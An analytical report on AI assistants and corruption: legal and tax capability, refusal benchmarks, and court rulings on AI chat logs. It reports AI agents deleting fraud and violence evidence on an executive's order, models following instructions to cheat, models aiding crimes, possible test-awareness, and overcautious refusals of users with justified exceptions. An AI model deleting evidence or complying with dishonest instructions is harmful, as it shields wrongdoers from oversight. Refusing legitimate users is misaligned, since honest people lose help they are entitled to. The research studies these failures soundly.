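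How much these shortcomings matter depends on what the document is for. Two companies that are merging may go to court over a missing clause. The contractor and the official in the road-repair case will never sue each other over their sham consultancy agreement, which only has to look ordinary to a bookkeeper or a bank. The strict pass rates therefore probably understate how useful AI would be for the paperwork that disguises a bribe. They are a fairer guide to how useful it would be for know-how. An official who asks whether he must declare a company owned by his brother needs the right answer, and one that is 96% complete may leave out the exception that applies to him.

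### Tax returns and tax shelters

Tax is a harder test of reasoning because a small mistake early in a calculation can make everything after it wrong. In *Law And Order*, Han, Takashima and colleagues (2026) asked models to work out US tax returns. GPT-6 got 38% of them entirely right by itself and 66% with web search. It got 95% right when it first turned the tax forms and instructions into a computer program, and 100% after correcting the program against other returns with known answers. Kimi K3, an open-weight model, went from 6% to 95% in much the same way.

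So a careful method can matter more than the choice of model. But the final corrections depended on tax returns that people had already worked out, and an official trying to hide a bribe would have no such returns to check against.

Planning to avoid tax is closer to structuring. In 2022 Andrew Blair-Stanek, a law professor at the University of Maryland, and two computer scientists, Nils Holzenberger and Benjamin Van Durme, proposed an AI system called Shelter Check. It would search tax law for loopholes so that the authorities could close them before tax advisers found them. The technology was not ready. *OpenAI Cribbed Our Tax Example, But Can GPT-4 Really Do Tax?* (2023) points out that GPT-4 answered wrongly in OpenAI's own demonstration of its tax skills.

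Blair-Stanek, Holzenberger and Van Durme (2025) reported the first full results in *Can LLMs Identify Tax Abuse?*. They reconstructed 36 known tax strategies, mostly from a public list of schemes that the US tax authority treats as abusive, and each took an expert at least nine hours. They then gave two models the relevant law and the client's circumstances and goals, and asked for a strategy. A tax expert graded the results from 0 to 3. OpenAI's o1-preview earned a 3 on 11 of the 36, and Claude 3.5 did so on seven.

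One of o1-preview's strategies appeared to be new. It used an investment fund to give the taxpayer most of the loss from a pair of opposite bets and little of the matching gain. It earned a 3, but the three researchers wrote for tax lawyers that it would probably lose in court and that the taxpayer would likely have to report it, according to TaxProf Blog's *ChatGPT Generates a Novel Tax Strategy* (2026). The grade measured whether the strategy worked under the laws in the prompt, and a court could apply other laws. Still, both models date from 2024, so the results are better read as a minimum for what AI can do now.

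The newer models that Blair-Stanek and colleagues tested were poor at recognising bad plans. The researchers changed one step in each of the 36 strategies so that it could not work, and asked the models whether the altered strategy was at least potentially viable. OpenAI's o3 wrongly answered yes for 12, Gemini 2.5 for 14 and Claude 4 for 20. The researchers had reworded the altered strategies until none of the three models classified any of them as legally correct.

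Both tax advisers and tax authorities could use the tool, so Blair-Stanek and colleagues published only five of the strategies and shared the full set with the tax authority. In *Can AI expose tax loopholes?*, Fratrič, Holzenberger and Amariles (2025) used a different method, translating tax rules into code and running scenarios to expose avoidance schemes.

Skill with tax shelters is limited evidence of skill at hiding bribes. A tax shelter has to hold up in an argument about what the law means, while a plan to hide a bribe, which is plainly illegal, works only if nobody looks closely. A model that is good at combining companies and transactions has part of the skill, but it may know little about which payments a particular bank tends to question.

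### Freelance projects and office work

AI scores have risen faster on general tests of paid work than on the legal tests. The Remote Labor Index gives AI agents 240 real freelance projects worth US$144,000 in total, according to The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs*. The score is the share of projects on which human graders judge the AI's work to be at least as good as a paid professional's. The best agent scored 2.5% in October 2025. Claude Fable 5 had reached 15.8% by July 2026, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, and Anthropic reported 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2 in November.

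The projects are mostly in areas such as design, video and data analysis, and success in these does not reliably predict success in legal work. In the Vals AI results, Claude Fable 5.2 completed 5% of the legal tasks, far fewer than several lesser-known models.

The research group Epoch AI applied a stricter standard, the one it expects its own employees to meet. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models on tasks from Epoch's work, and none met that standard on any task. The models tended to rely on their first attempt, had trouble picking out the most important findings, and preferred their own output to better work by people.

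Those weaknesses would matter to a client who wants an adviser's judgement, but less to an official whose only alternative is guessing.

### Who pays for a wrong answer

The best-known error in AI legal work is citing an authority that does not exist, such as an invented court case. Drozdov and colleagues cite earlier research in which commercial legal AI tools made things up in 17% to 33% of queries. In their own test, 4.3% of answers included every required point but failed because a web address was invalid or did not lead to the source claimed. In one version of Harvey's test, an invented citation is enough to score zero on the main measure, according to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026).

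Omissions were more common. The models missed at least one of the most important points on 29.5% of the questions in *Legal Research Bench*. Omissions are harder for a client to catch than invented cases, because he cannot look up an exception he has never heard of.

Models can also give outdated law, because they learned it from texts written before their training ended. Searching largely fixes this. With search tools, the models did about as well on questions about whether a rule was still in force as on other questions. Without any tools, Claude Opus 4.8's score fell from 42.9% to 8.7%. Someone who runs an open-weight model offline for privacy also gives up the searches that make its legal answers usable.

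AI models are probably also weaker on the law of smaller or poorer countries. Most of these tests cover only the United States, whose statutes and court decisions are plentiful online. *TaxPraBen* (2026), a test of Chinese tax practice, found that Chinese models did better on Chinese tax terms and policies, but that all models struggled with the reasoning. An official in a country that publishes few of its court decisions could easily get an answer that is correct only under another country's law.

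Law firms deal with such errors by having a lawyer check the work. At Claude Opus 4.8's rates, a fully correct research answer cost about US$7 on average, counting failed attempts, but only someone who knows the law can tell which answer is fully correct. A corrupt client would struggle to get the work checked, because the lawyer who could do it is the gatekeeper he was trying to avoid. He could ask a second model instead, but when Blair-Stanek and colleagues had models grade tax strategies, the models' grades matched the expert's poorly. The correlation was between 0.30 and 0.48, where 1 would be perfect agreement.

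An honest client who gets bad advice from a lawyer can complain to the lawyer's regulator or sue. A corrupt client can hardly do either, so he suffers the consequences of a mistake whether his adviser is a lawyer or an AI assistant. But a lawyer who knowingly helps him, unlike an AI assistant, also risks prison if the plan fails, and so has a strong reason to avoid mistakes.

### Can an AI agent form the company?

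AI agents can now do long stretches of business work with little supervision. One Useful Thing's *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI* reports that Claude Fable 5.2, when told to launch a business that would earn at least US$20,000 a year, screened 22 ideas and chose a newsletter for equipment sales staff. The model then read public agendas from 201 local governments to produce the first issues, and drew up a marketing plan and prices. On AutomationBench, a test of business workflows, Gemini 4 Carbon led with 53.9% and Fable 5.2 scored 51.4%, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's new Claude Fable and Mythos models deliver momentum ahead of IPO*.

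Much less evidence exists on whether agents can register a company or open a bank account from start to finish. The forms are simpler than the work Fable 5.2 did for the newsletter, so skill is unlikely to be the obstacle. *AI, human accountability and company ownership* (ACAMS Today, 2025), by Andres Knobel of the Tax Justice Network, a campaign group, considers the legal obstacles. Britain's form requires the name and address of every initial shareholder, and an AI agent has no official name or address. But EU countries must let people form at least some private companies online, and in Estonia this can take less than two hours. Knobel worries that agents could lie about who they are and set up companies with no human owner. He proposes suspending online formation until officials can reliably tell whether the applicant is a person, and requiring someone to appear in person.

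His article explores a possible future and does not test any agents. It also concerns agents that act on their own account, which is a different problem from the one in the road-repair case. There, the agent can fill in the form with the official's details, and the official can show his own passport and face if the registry or the bank asks for them. The check therefore does little to stop the agent's work, but it does prevent the official from staying anonymous, because his name is now on the record next to the company that receives the money.

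He still needs a nominee who agrees to pass the check for him if he wants to keep his name off the record. In the United States, a new company has no federal duty to report its owner, so the bank would normally be the first to ask who owns it.

### Twenty dollars a month

OpenAI offers GPT-6.2 Astra for US$20 a month, according to its researcher Noam Brown, quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*. Zhang and colleagues report that standard rates exceed US$1,000 an hour at the top group of American law firms and are about US$600 at other firms. A month of the assistant therefore costs about as much as two minutes of a lawyer's time at the lower rate.

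| What the client buys | Price in US$ |
|---|---|
| One legal research question, Claude Opus 4.8 | 2.97 |
| One of Harvey's legal tasks, Gemini 4 Argon | 10.55 |
| A month of GPT-6.2 Astra | 20 |
| An hour with an American lawyer | about 600 to over 1,000 |
| An anonymous shell company (2011 prices) | 800 to 6,000 |
| A local person to lend a name and open accounts in Florida (2011–12 offer) | at least 5,000 a month |
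| A New York law firm to arrange a minister's purchases (2014 quote) | 50,000 to 100,000 |

AI makes advice and drafting almost free, but a client who needs a company or a nominee must still pay for one. Ten hours with a lawyer who charges US$600 an hour would cost US$6,000. That is 3% of the US$200,000 bribe in the road-repair case, but more than the full value of a US$5,000 bribe.

Wealthy clients still pay for lawyers. The 100 largest American firms' revenue grew by 13% in 2025, while a sample of 50 of them billed barely more hours than the year before. Zhang and colleagues suggest that clients may be moving routine work to cheaper firms and keeping the expensive ones for work that depends on judgement, reputation or a long relationship. They found no clear sign that companies had hired more in-house lawyers because of AI.

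### People who would otherwise go without

The clearest change has come among people who go to court without a lawyer. Zhang and colleagues describe their choice with a simple model. A claim is worth *v* if it succeeds. A lawyer costs *p* and wins with probability π<sub>L</sub>. Someone who acts alone has a lower chance of winning, π<sub>S</sub>, and must do drafting work worth *d*, but AI removes a share *a* of that work. The three options are then worth:

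- hiring a lawyer: π<sub>L</sub>*v* − *p*
- acting alone: π<sub>S</sub>*v* − (1 − *a*)*d*
- dropping the claim: 0

Acting alone is the best choice for claims worth between (1 − *a*)*d*/π<sub>S</sub> and [*p* − (1 − *a*)*d*]/(π<sub>L</sub> − π<sub>S</sub>).

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a lawyer costs US$30,000 and wins 80% of the time, while someone acting alone wins 50% of the time and does US$5,000 worth of drafting. Without AI, people act alone on claims worth between US$10,000 and about US$83,000. If AI removes 80% of the drafting, the range becomes US$2,000 to about US$97,000. People with claims between about US$83,000 and US$97,000 would otherwise have hired a lawyer, so AI is a substitute for one. People with claims between US$2,000 and US$10,000 would otherwise have dropped them, so AI gives them uplift without replacing a lawyer.

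American court records are consistent with this. The share of non-prisoner federal civil cases involving someone without a lawyer stayed between 9.5% and 12.1% for nearly two decades, then reached 16.8% in the 2025 fiscal year. Zhang and colleagues estimated that this share rose 6.6 percentage points more than it did among prisoners' petitions in the same 89 court districts, or 5.7 points more after allowing for an earlier trend. The comparison is imperfect because about 90% of prisoners already represented themselves, which left little room for an increase. Household spending on legal services did not fall, so many of the new litigants may be people who would not have hired a lawyer anyway. The figures do not show how many of them won.

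An official who has been offered a bribe faces a similar choice, except that his third option is to refuse it. The model also leaves out his loss if the scheme fails, *L*. He may lose his job and his freedom, while a litigant whose claim fails loses only his time and fees. With this loss included, acting alone is worth π<sub>S</sub>*v* − (1 − π<sub>S</sub>)*L* − (1 − *a*)*d*. An assistant that only saves him drafting reduces the last term, which is probably the smallest. To change many officials' minds, it would have to raise π<sub>S</sub>, or at least make them believe that it had.

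## Tests of whether AI assistants refuse corrupt requests

In 2024 Strise, a Norwegian company that sells anti-money-laundering software to banks, gave an early demonstration that ChatGPT would sometimes help with financial crime. *ChatGPT can be tricked into telling people how to commit crimes* (Cooban, 2024) reports that Strise obtained advice on laundering money across borders and lists of ways to evade sanctions. Strise's chief executive compared using ChatGPT to having "a corrupt financial adviser on your desktop". But ChatGPT refused when CNN asked it directly how to evade sanctions against Russia.

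Strise had a product to sell, and a few examples do not show how often ChatGPT refused or whether its advice would have worked. Researchers have since measured refusals more systematically.

### The same dishonest instructions for people and machines

In *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*, Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues (2025) gave human and AI agents identical instructions to cheat. The main task was a dice game in which participants saw ten rolls of a die and earned one cent for every point they reported. The rolls added up to 35, so an honest participant earned 35 cents, and one who reported ten sixes earned 60.

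In one experiment, 390 people wrote instructions for an agent that would report the rolls for them. The researchers gave these instructions to 975 other people and to GPT-4, and later to GPT-4o (May 2024), Claude 3.5 Sonnet (October 2024) and Llama 3.3 (December 2024). The human agents could earn up to 50 cents by reporting what the writer wanted, so refusing to cheat cost them money.

A second set of experiments replaced the dice task with a tax-reporting task. Participants earned money by sorting numbers and then told an agent how much of it to declare. The 35% tax went to the Red Cross, so cheating took money from a charity.

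Human agents followed only about 25% to 40% of the instructions to cheat as much as possible. The AI models followed about 95% of them in the dice game and about 60% in the tax task. The models may have complied less in the tax task because their training presumably included many more warnings about tax evasion than about misreported dice.

The people in this comparison were strangers recruited online, who had no licence or clients to lose. Professional enablers could be more or less willing to cheat than they were. The stakes were a few cents, and nobody risked punishment. Still, the experiments show that AI models, at least those from 2023 and 2024, can follow an instruction without objecting when many ordinary people would refuse it.

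Köbis and colleagues also studied how delegation affects the person giving the orders. They used simple computer programs instead of AI assistants and varied how people instructed them. Among participants who reported their own rolls, 95% were honest. That share fell to about 75% among those who had to write exact rules for the program, and to about 50% among those who had to choose example data for it to copy. When people only had to set a dial between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit", about 15% chose full accuracy. The results were almost the same when delegating was optional.

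The researchers think this happens because a vague instruction lets people profit from cheating without having to spell it out. Instructions in ordinary language had a much weaker effect. About a quarter of these instructions asked for cheating, and in the dice game people did not request significantly more cheating from machines than from human agents. In the tax task, they intended machines to declare 82.9% of their income and human agents to declare 85.0%.

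A contractor who types a request for a sham agreement can therefore hardly claim ignorance of the wrongdoing. He can claim it more easily if he tells an AI agent to win the road-repair contract and does not ask how. But sales agents on commission have long given people the same excuse, and the experiments did not test people who gave a human agent only a profit target.

### Requests built from court cases

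Wang, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models' Complicit Responses to Illicit Instructions across Socio-Legal Contexts*, tested AI models with requests based on real crimes. They had a model retell court judgments in the first person and, where possible, turn the completed crime into a plan. Each story ended with a request for help, such as how to commit the crime or what false excuse to give afterwards. The resulting test, EVIL, covers 269 offences and contains 5,747 requests, 2,842 from Chinese cases and 2,905 from American ones.

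The table shows the percentage of requests for which each model gave no illicit help. Three of the models come from the same period but differ in whether they reason before answering, and two are listed both with and without this reasoning.

| Model | First released | Chinese cases | US cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | July 2024 | 83 | 85 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | March 2025 | 82 | 67 |
| Qwen3 8B, reasoning | April 2025 | 76 | 44 |
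| Qwen3 8B | April 2025 | 72 | 50 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, reasoning | April 2025 | 68 | 68 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | April 2025 | 66 | 58 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | December 2024 | 63 | 59 |
| o3-mini | January 2025 | 60 | 71 |
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | 57 | 57 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | January 2025 | 56 | 53 |
| Mistral Small 3.1 | March 2025 | 33 | 46 |
| Magistral Small | June 2025 | 15 | 25 |

GPT-4o, then one of the most widely used models, gave some illicit help with about 43% of the requests. Llama 3.1 did best, mostly by giving very short refusals. It almost never warned users about the consequences or suggested a lawful alternative, whereas Gemini 2.5 Pro did so for most requests.

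An answer failed if it contained any information that could help with the crime, even if that information was easy to find elsewhere, so the 43% figure is weak evidence of how much the assistants would add to what a criminal could already find. GPT-4o graded the answers, including its own, but it agreed with human raters more than 96% of the time.

Wang and colleagues compare broad groups of crimes but do not discuss bribery separately. GPT-4o, DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini were more willing to help with crimes against society as a whole, such as money laundering and drug dealing, than with crimes against a person or someone's property. The gap was roughly 5 to 12 percentage points, depending on the model and the country, and in one of the eight comparisons it could be due to chance. The models were also more helpful with non-violent crimes than with violent ones, and in the Chinese cases they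 were more helpful with crimes that carry short sentences.

The result for crimes against society fits money laundering better than bribery, because the FBI's classification, which the researchers used for the American cases, counts laundering as a crime against society and bribery as a crime against property. The finding on violence applies to both laundering and bribery. Wang and colleagues suggest that models learn from news reports and encyclopedias, which focus on violent and sensational crimes, and so have weaker safeguards against common, undramatic ones. That explanation would cover corruption such as a sham consultancy agreement.

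The models were also roughly 5 to 17 points more likely to supply a false excuse than to help commit the crime. Most of the excuses in EVIL were legal defences, such as claiming not to have known the law. Explaining away a suspicious payment is a similar task, but the test does not measure it directly.

### An order to delete evidence

An AI agent inside a company can destroy evidence as well as give advice. In *I must delete the evidence*, Rivasseau (2026) tested 16 models as agents monitoring staff messages at a fictional cryptocurrency company, with orders to protect the company's profits and obey its chief executive. In the messages, an employee finds evidence of fraud and plans to report it to the authorities. He goes to meet the chief executive, then writes that he is trapped and bleeding. The chief executive orders the agent to delete everything the employee wrote that day.

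Rivasseau ran the scenario ten times on each model in early January 2026 and classified the 160 responses by hand.

| Model | First released | Runs in which it deleted evidence |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | December 2025 | 0 of 10 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | May 2025 | 0 of 10 |
| o3 | April 2025 | 0 of 10 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | June 2024 | 0 of 10 |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | November 2025 | 5 of 10 |
| Grok 4 | July 2025 | 5 of 10 |
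| Llama 3.3 70B | December 2024 | 7 of 10 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | December 2025 | 9 of 10 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | November 2025 | 9 of 10 |
| GLM-4.7 | December 2025 | 10 of 10 |
| Mistral Large 3 | December 2025 | 10 of 10 |
| Nova 2 Lite | December 2025 | 10 of 10 |
| Llama 3.3 Nemotron Super 1.5 | July 2025 | 10 of 10 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | April 2025 | 10 of 10 |
| GPT-4.1 | April 2025 | 10 of 10 |
| Grok 3 | February 2025 | 10 of 10 |

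The models obeyed in 105 of the 160 runs. In 85 of those, they wrote that the messages were evidence of fraud or violence before deleting them. Grok 4 twice deleted the evidence of fraud but kept the evidence of violence, which fits the pattern in EVIL.

Newer models were not reliably better. GPT-5.2 tried to get help for the injured employee in all ten runs, while GLM-4.7 and Mistral Large 3, released the same month, obeyed every time. How a developer trains its models seems to matter more than when it releases them. In *I Can't Believe It's Corrupt*, Vedanta and Kumaraguru (2026) put AI agents in simulated government posts and found that the structure of authority generally affected corrupt outcomes more than the choice of model did.

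Ten runs of one scenario are a small sample, since a model that obeyed one time in five would still refuse all ten times about 11% of the time. Rivasseau also adjusted the scenario during early trials and found that small wording changes altered what some models did. The four models that always refused may have recognised that they were being tested, because the scenario resembles a public one from Anthropic. When Rivasseau asked them about this, Claude Sonnet 4 always answered that it was in a test and GPT-5.2 usually did, but the question itself may have made them suspect one.

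The scenario resembles a case at Odebrecht, where a senior executive told employees to delete incriminating records. Each employee given such an order can refuse it or later describe it to a prosecutor. A company that gives the job to an obedient AI agent has fewer people who could do either. This matters mostly to large companies, since a contractor with a dozen employees can delete his own messages.

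### Newer models and ordinary-looking requests

Few corrupt clients would describe their plans as openly as the users in EVIL do. In *TenetBench*, Anichkov, Vinogradov and colleagues (2026) used requests that look more like ordinary work. They generated requests that would each breach a particular clause in one of 15 Russian-language codes of professional ethics, for auditors, notaries, advocates and others. They paired each one with a legitimate request from a professional in the same situation. Specialists judged nearly all the improper requests plausible for the profession.

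The researchers tried 279 of these pairs on 14 models. The oldest, Qwen3-32B, dates from April 2025, and the newest, including Claude Sonnet 5, Qwen3.6 and DeepSeek-V4-Flash, date from 2026. In 85% of cases, Claude Sonnet 5 avoided writing text that breached the code. Two versions of Qwen3.6, an open-weight model, did so in 72% and 61%. None of the other eleven exceeded 36%. DeepSeek-V4-Flash scored 26% and a later version 29%. None of the tests described here includes the strongest models of late 2026, such as Claude Fable 5.2 or GPT-6.2 Astra.

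Only 11 of the improper requests concerned corruption. The three best models avoided a breach in 20 of their 33 answers to these requests (61%), and the other eleven models did so in 19 of 121 (16%). The results were similar for the 77 requests about conflicts of interest, a larger and so more reliable sample. The three best models avoided a breach in 65% of those answers, and the rest did so in 14%. Breaching a professional code is often not a crime, so these figures probably overstate how readily the models would help with a bribe.

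A warning was a poor sign that the assistant would withhold the improper text. Of the 551 answers that contained a warning but no refusal, 400 included the text.

The eleven weaker models did particularly badly when the code required the professional to do something, such as disclose an interest. They complied with those clauses 14% of the time, compared with 29% for clauses that prohibit something. A request to breach a duty of disclosure is usually a request for a document that omits something, and the document can look normal. Much of the paperwork in bribery schemes is like this. For example, the consultancy agreement in the road-repair case leaves out only the fact that the official owns the consultancy.

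### When honest and corrupt users ask for the same thing

Honest and corrupt users can make the same requests. A small exporter with a real sales agent abroad needs a consultancy agreement, perhaps with a fee that depends on winning the contract, and a contractor who wants to bribe an official needs the same document. Both might ask where it is cheapest to form a company, or what a bank will ask about its owner. An official who asks whether he must declare his brother's company may be planning to hide it or trying to fill in the form correctly. Even someone who wants to keep their name off a public register may have an innocent reason, such as a stalker.

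In *TenetBench*, Claude Sonnet 5 refused 187 of the 279 improper requests outright and only 7 of their legitimate twins. No model refused more than 8 twins. But the twins asked for different things, in mostly different words, so a model could tell them apart from the text. The results therefore don't show that a model can tell users like the contractor and the exporter apart. If both send the same sentence, any rule that refuses one also refuses the other.

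Suppose that 1,000 people ask for a consultancy agreement and ten of them are corrupt (an invented figure). If the corrupt and honest requests differed as clearly as the pairs in *TenetBench*, a model with Claude Sonnet 5's refusal rates would refuse about seven of the ten corrupt users and 25 of the 990 honest ones. Most of the people it refused would be honest, but they would make up only about 2.5% of honest users. If all the requests read alike, refusing seven corrupt users would mean also refusing about 660 honest ones.

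People also find it hard to judge whether an answer breaches the clause. Three specialists rated a large sample of the answers in *TenetBench*, and all three agreed only 75% of the time.

Some models already refuse many people who have a good reason to ask. *Blind Refusal* (2026) tested requests for help getting round rules, some of them unjust, absurd or imposed by someone with no right to do so. When nothing was wrong with the rule, Claude Opus 4.6 helped 3% of the time and the reasoning version of GPT-5.4 never did. When the user had a justified exception, Claude Opus 4.6 helped 29% of the time and GPT-5.4 less than 5%. These models, both from early 2026, were evidently good at refusing people who openly wanted to break a rule, but GPT-5.4 withheld help almost as often from people with a justified exception.

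*You Shouldn't Have Asked* (2026), a study of models that included GPT-5.3, found that they refused about 95% of requests involving violent crime but only 47% of requests for specialised advice, a category that covers legal, financial and medical questions. A lower rate is reasonable for advice because much of it is harmless, but questions about companies and contracts fall in this category, where models often answer.

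AI assistants have difficulty refusing to draft paperwork for corrupt schemes, because a request for a contract need not reveal what the contract is for. They can more easily refuse to supply know-how, at least when the client is a beginner. An official who has never hidden money needs advice that fits his circumstances, and he has to describe them to get it, so he is more likely to be refused than an experienced fixer who only wants a document drafted. An honest official who describes a real conflict of interest in order to deal with it properly may get the same refusal.

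### What the developers' rules say

Developers' published rules deal mainly with requests whose purpose is plain. According to Cooban, OpenAI's usage policies in 2024 stated that the company could suspend or terminate accounts for violations and that it trained its models to refuse harmful instructions. Anthropic's and Google's 2025 rules also prohibited illegal activity in general terms.

The February 2025 version of OpenAI's Model Spec, a public document on how its models should behave, was more specific. It instructed models to refuse to facilitate illicit acts and, if a user stated an illicit purpose, generally to decline even help they would otherwise give. Under these rules, a model should refuse to draft an agreement for a contractor who says it will disguise a bribe, but should draft it if the contractor doesn't mention the bribe. This is a sensible way to treat honest users, but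 it makes the protection depend on corrupt users revealing their purpose.

The experiments by Köbis and colleagues suggest that general principles alone do little to stop AI models from cheating. When the researchers added a reminder about fairness and integrity, based on values that OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta profess, GPT-4 usually stopped cheating in the dice game, but the three newer models usually carried on. An explicit ban on misreporting the dice worked best, provided it came directly after the user's instruction. A person who wants to cheat will not add such a ban, so the developer or an employer would have to foresee the particular kind of dishonesty and add the ban themselves.

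An equally specific ban is difficult to write for bribery. Forbidding false invoices is easy, but the model cannot see whether the consultant did the work. Forbidding consultancy agreements would stop every honest exporter as well as the contractor. The model could instead ask who owns the consultancy and what it will do for its fee, much as the American Bar Association now expects lawyers to do. Some careless users would reveal the bribe in their answers. But a lawyer can insist on seeing a passport or a company record before continuing, while an AI assistant in an ordinary conversation usually has only the user's word.

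### Why these rates cannot be compared with those for lawyers

GPT-4o's 43% is not comparable with the 12 of 13 New York law firms that made suggestions in the undercover test, or with the 22% of formation agents' replies that asked for no identification. These figures measure different things, so we can't use them to judge whether AI models or professionals are more scrupulous.

The customers in *Global Shell Games* never mentioned a crime, unlike the users in EVIL, who described one. A model failed if it gave any useful information, whereas a formation agent had to offer an actual company to fail. Chatbots almost always reply, but most formation agents did not, so the agents' failure rate depends heavily on whether silence counts as a refusal. The New York test is closer to EVIL because its story was openly corrupt, but it covered only firms that agreed to a meeting.

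Another difference is that the New York lawyers could still have refused to go further after making their suggestions, while an AI model's answer may be all the client wanted from it.

A fair test would send the same requests to lawyers, accountants and current AI models, and have experts grade the answers without knowing who wrote them. No one seems to have run such a test with professionals and requests involving bribery. Köbis and colleagues ran a similar one, but it used a dice task and strangers instead of professionals.

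Kraakman judged a gatekeeper by whether a client who is refused can find help elsewhere, and even a fair comparison of averages would not show that. In Rivasseau's test, four models always refused and twelve obeyed at least half the time, so the average depends mainly on which models the researcher included. The strict models would protect the public only if the lenient ones were much less capable or harder to obtain, but several of the lenient ones were among the best available at the time.

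A client also risks less when an AI assistant refuses to help him than when a person does. An accountant who turns the contractor down has learned what he is planning. If an AI assistant turns him down, he loses only a little time, unless the company behind it keeps the conversation or passes it to the police.

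## What an AI company records, reports and must hand over

AI companies often keep conversations, and in the United States prosecutors can read them. Bradley Heppner, a Texas financial executive, used Claude, Anthropic's AI assistant, to work on his defence against fraud charges and claimed that legal privilege protected the results. In *United States v. Heppner*, Rakoff (2026) ruled that it did not. The judge knew of no earlier American decision on the question.

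### Thirty-one documents

Prosecutors accused Heppner of defrauding investors in GWG Holdings, a listed company, of more than US$150 million, partly through undisclosed deals with two private companies he controlled. In 2025, after he had received a grand jury subpoena and knew he was the target of the investigation, he used Claude to prepare reports on what he might argue in his defence. His lawyers had not asked him to use Claude, but he gave it some information from them and later shared the reports with them. When FBI agents arrested him that November, they searched his home and seized about 31 documents recording his exchanges with Claude. A jury convicted him in May 2026, according to *Ex-Beneficient CEO Convicted In $150M Shell Co. Fraud* (Eslinger, 2026).

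American attorney-client privilege covers communications between a client and a lawyer that both keep confidential and that are made to obtain legal advice. Rakoff held that Heppner's exchanges with Claude failed at least two of these three tests. The fact that Claude is not a lawyer was enough to defeat the claim. Rakoff drew here on the law professor Ira Robbins, who argues that every recognised privilege requires a trusting human relationship, such as one with a licensed professional who owes the client duties and can face discipline.

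The exchanges were also not confidential. Anthropic told users in its privacy policy that it collected what they typed and what Claude answered, used both for training, and might disclose personal data in connection with disputes even without a subpoena.

Rakoff found the third test, the purpose of the exchanges, a closer call. Heppner's lawyers said he had used Claude in order to talk to them. But Heppner had acted on his own initiative, so Rakoff asked whether he had wanted legal advice from Claude itself, which tells users it cannot give any. If the lawyers had directed him to use it, Claude might have counted as their agent, as an accountant working for a law firm sometimes does.

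A related American rule, the work-product doctrine, protects material prepared for litigation. Rakoff held that it did not apply either, because Heppner had written the documents alone and they did not reflect his lawyers' strategy.

The court added in a footnote that even if some of what Heppner typed had been privileged advice from his lawyers, he gave up the privilege by sharing it with Claude. This may worry honest clients more than the main ruling does, because someone who asks an AI assistant to check his lawyer's advice could lose protection he already had.

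The privacy policy argument is the weaker part of the opinion, since email companies also hold their users' messages and sometimes disclose them. But the result doesn't depend on it, because on Rakoff's reasoning an AI company would not be a lawyer even if it promised perfect secrecy.

### Civil courts go another way

Several courts have protected AI conversations in civil cases as work product. The first such ruling came a week before Rakoff's written opinion. Perkins Coie's *Heppner and Gilbarco* describes how a Michigan magistrate judge refused to make a woman representing herself hand over material from her use of AI. Work product normally loses its protection when it reaches an opponent, or is likely to, and the judge reasoned that AI programs are "tools, not persons".

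In Colorado, Dominguez Braswell (2026) addressed the point about privacy policies in her ruling in *Morgan v. V2X, Inc*. Google has access to millions of people's emails, but she did not think this ended their claim to confidentiality. She considered the case for privacy arguably stronger with AI assistants, because their makers design them to invite candid disclosure. Archie Morgan, who was suing his former employer without a lawyer, could protect his case preparation from disclosure, but he had to name the AI tool he had used with the employer's confidential documents. She also barred him from putting such documents into ordinary consumer tools.

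Two state courts limited access to ChatGPT records in June 2026. In New York, the opponents of a man without a lawyer subpoenaed OpenAI for his entire ChatGPT account, and the judge quashed the subpoena. In Texas, a business court protected a company's ChatGPT conversations, though the company still had to produce some pages and disclose which of its opponents' documents it had given to ChatGPT. Foley's *Texas Business Court Weighs In on Discoverability of AI Prompts* (2026) calls the decision an express rejection of Rakoff's reasoning.

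Lee, Ryan and colleagues (2026), in *When Your Litigation Team Uses ChatGPT*, see little real conflict, because Heppner had lawyers but acted without them, whereas someone who represents himself is both client and advocate. This distinction explains Colorado and New York better than Texas, where the company had lawyers. The wording of the Texas rule, which covers material prepared "by or for a party", probably mattered more there. Mondaq's *Are Your Conversations With AI Shielded From Discovery* notes a similar difference between the federal rules for civil cases and the usual approach in criminal ones.

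In a federal case in Nevada, a magistrate judge ordered an expert witness who had used ChatGPT to research and draft his report to produce all 40 pages of the conversation log. In September the district judge protected his questions and drafts but not ChatGPT's summaries of earlier cases, according to National Law Review's *An Expert's AI History Is Not an Open Book*.

These rulings would hardly help the official in the road-repair case. Gunderson Dettmer's *Client Insight* (2026) points out that the Michigan, Colorado, Texas and New York decisions concern work product, meaning material prepared for a lawsuit, and not attorney-client privilege. An official who asks an assistant how to own a company without his name on it is not preparing for a lawsuit.

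### The lawyer's file and the company's log

A corrupt official would not get complete secrecy from a lawyer, because legal privilege has an exception for crime. But prosecutors have to show that the exception applies, usually before they have read the advice. If the official asks an AI assistant instead, prosecutors need a warrant to read the conversation but have no privilege to overcome. OpenAI requires a subpoena or similar order from American authorities for account details, and a warrant or its equivalent for the content of conversations (OpenAI, 2025). In civil cases, it promises to notify users before disclosing their data, where the law allows (OpenAI, 2026).

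Conversation logs can also be unusually revealing. The Washington Post found chatbot conversations cited in 12 court cases over two years, according to Digital Trends' *Personal chats with ChatGPT are increasingly appearing in courts*. In one case, a Missouri man asked ChatGPT whether investigators could tell that he had damaged 17 cars. He let the police search his phone, where they found the conversation, and later pleaded guilty.

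In corruption cases, prosecutors could use such a log to prove what a defendant knew, which they lacked the evidence to do against Mossack Fonseca's founders. An official who explains his problem to an assistant may say that the money is a bribe.

Prosecutors benefit only if they know whom to ask about. The companies' figures suggest that they have seldom asked.

| Government requests | OpenAI, July–December 2025 | OpenAI, January–June 2026 | Anthropic, July–December 2025 |
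|---|---|---|---|
| For account data without conversations | 224 | 620 | 20 |
| For conversations and other content | 75 | 146 | 2 |
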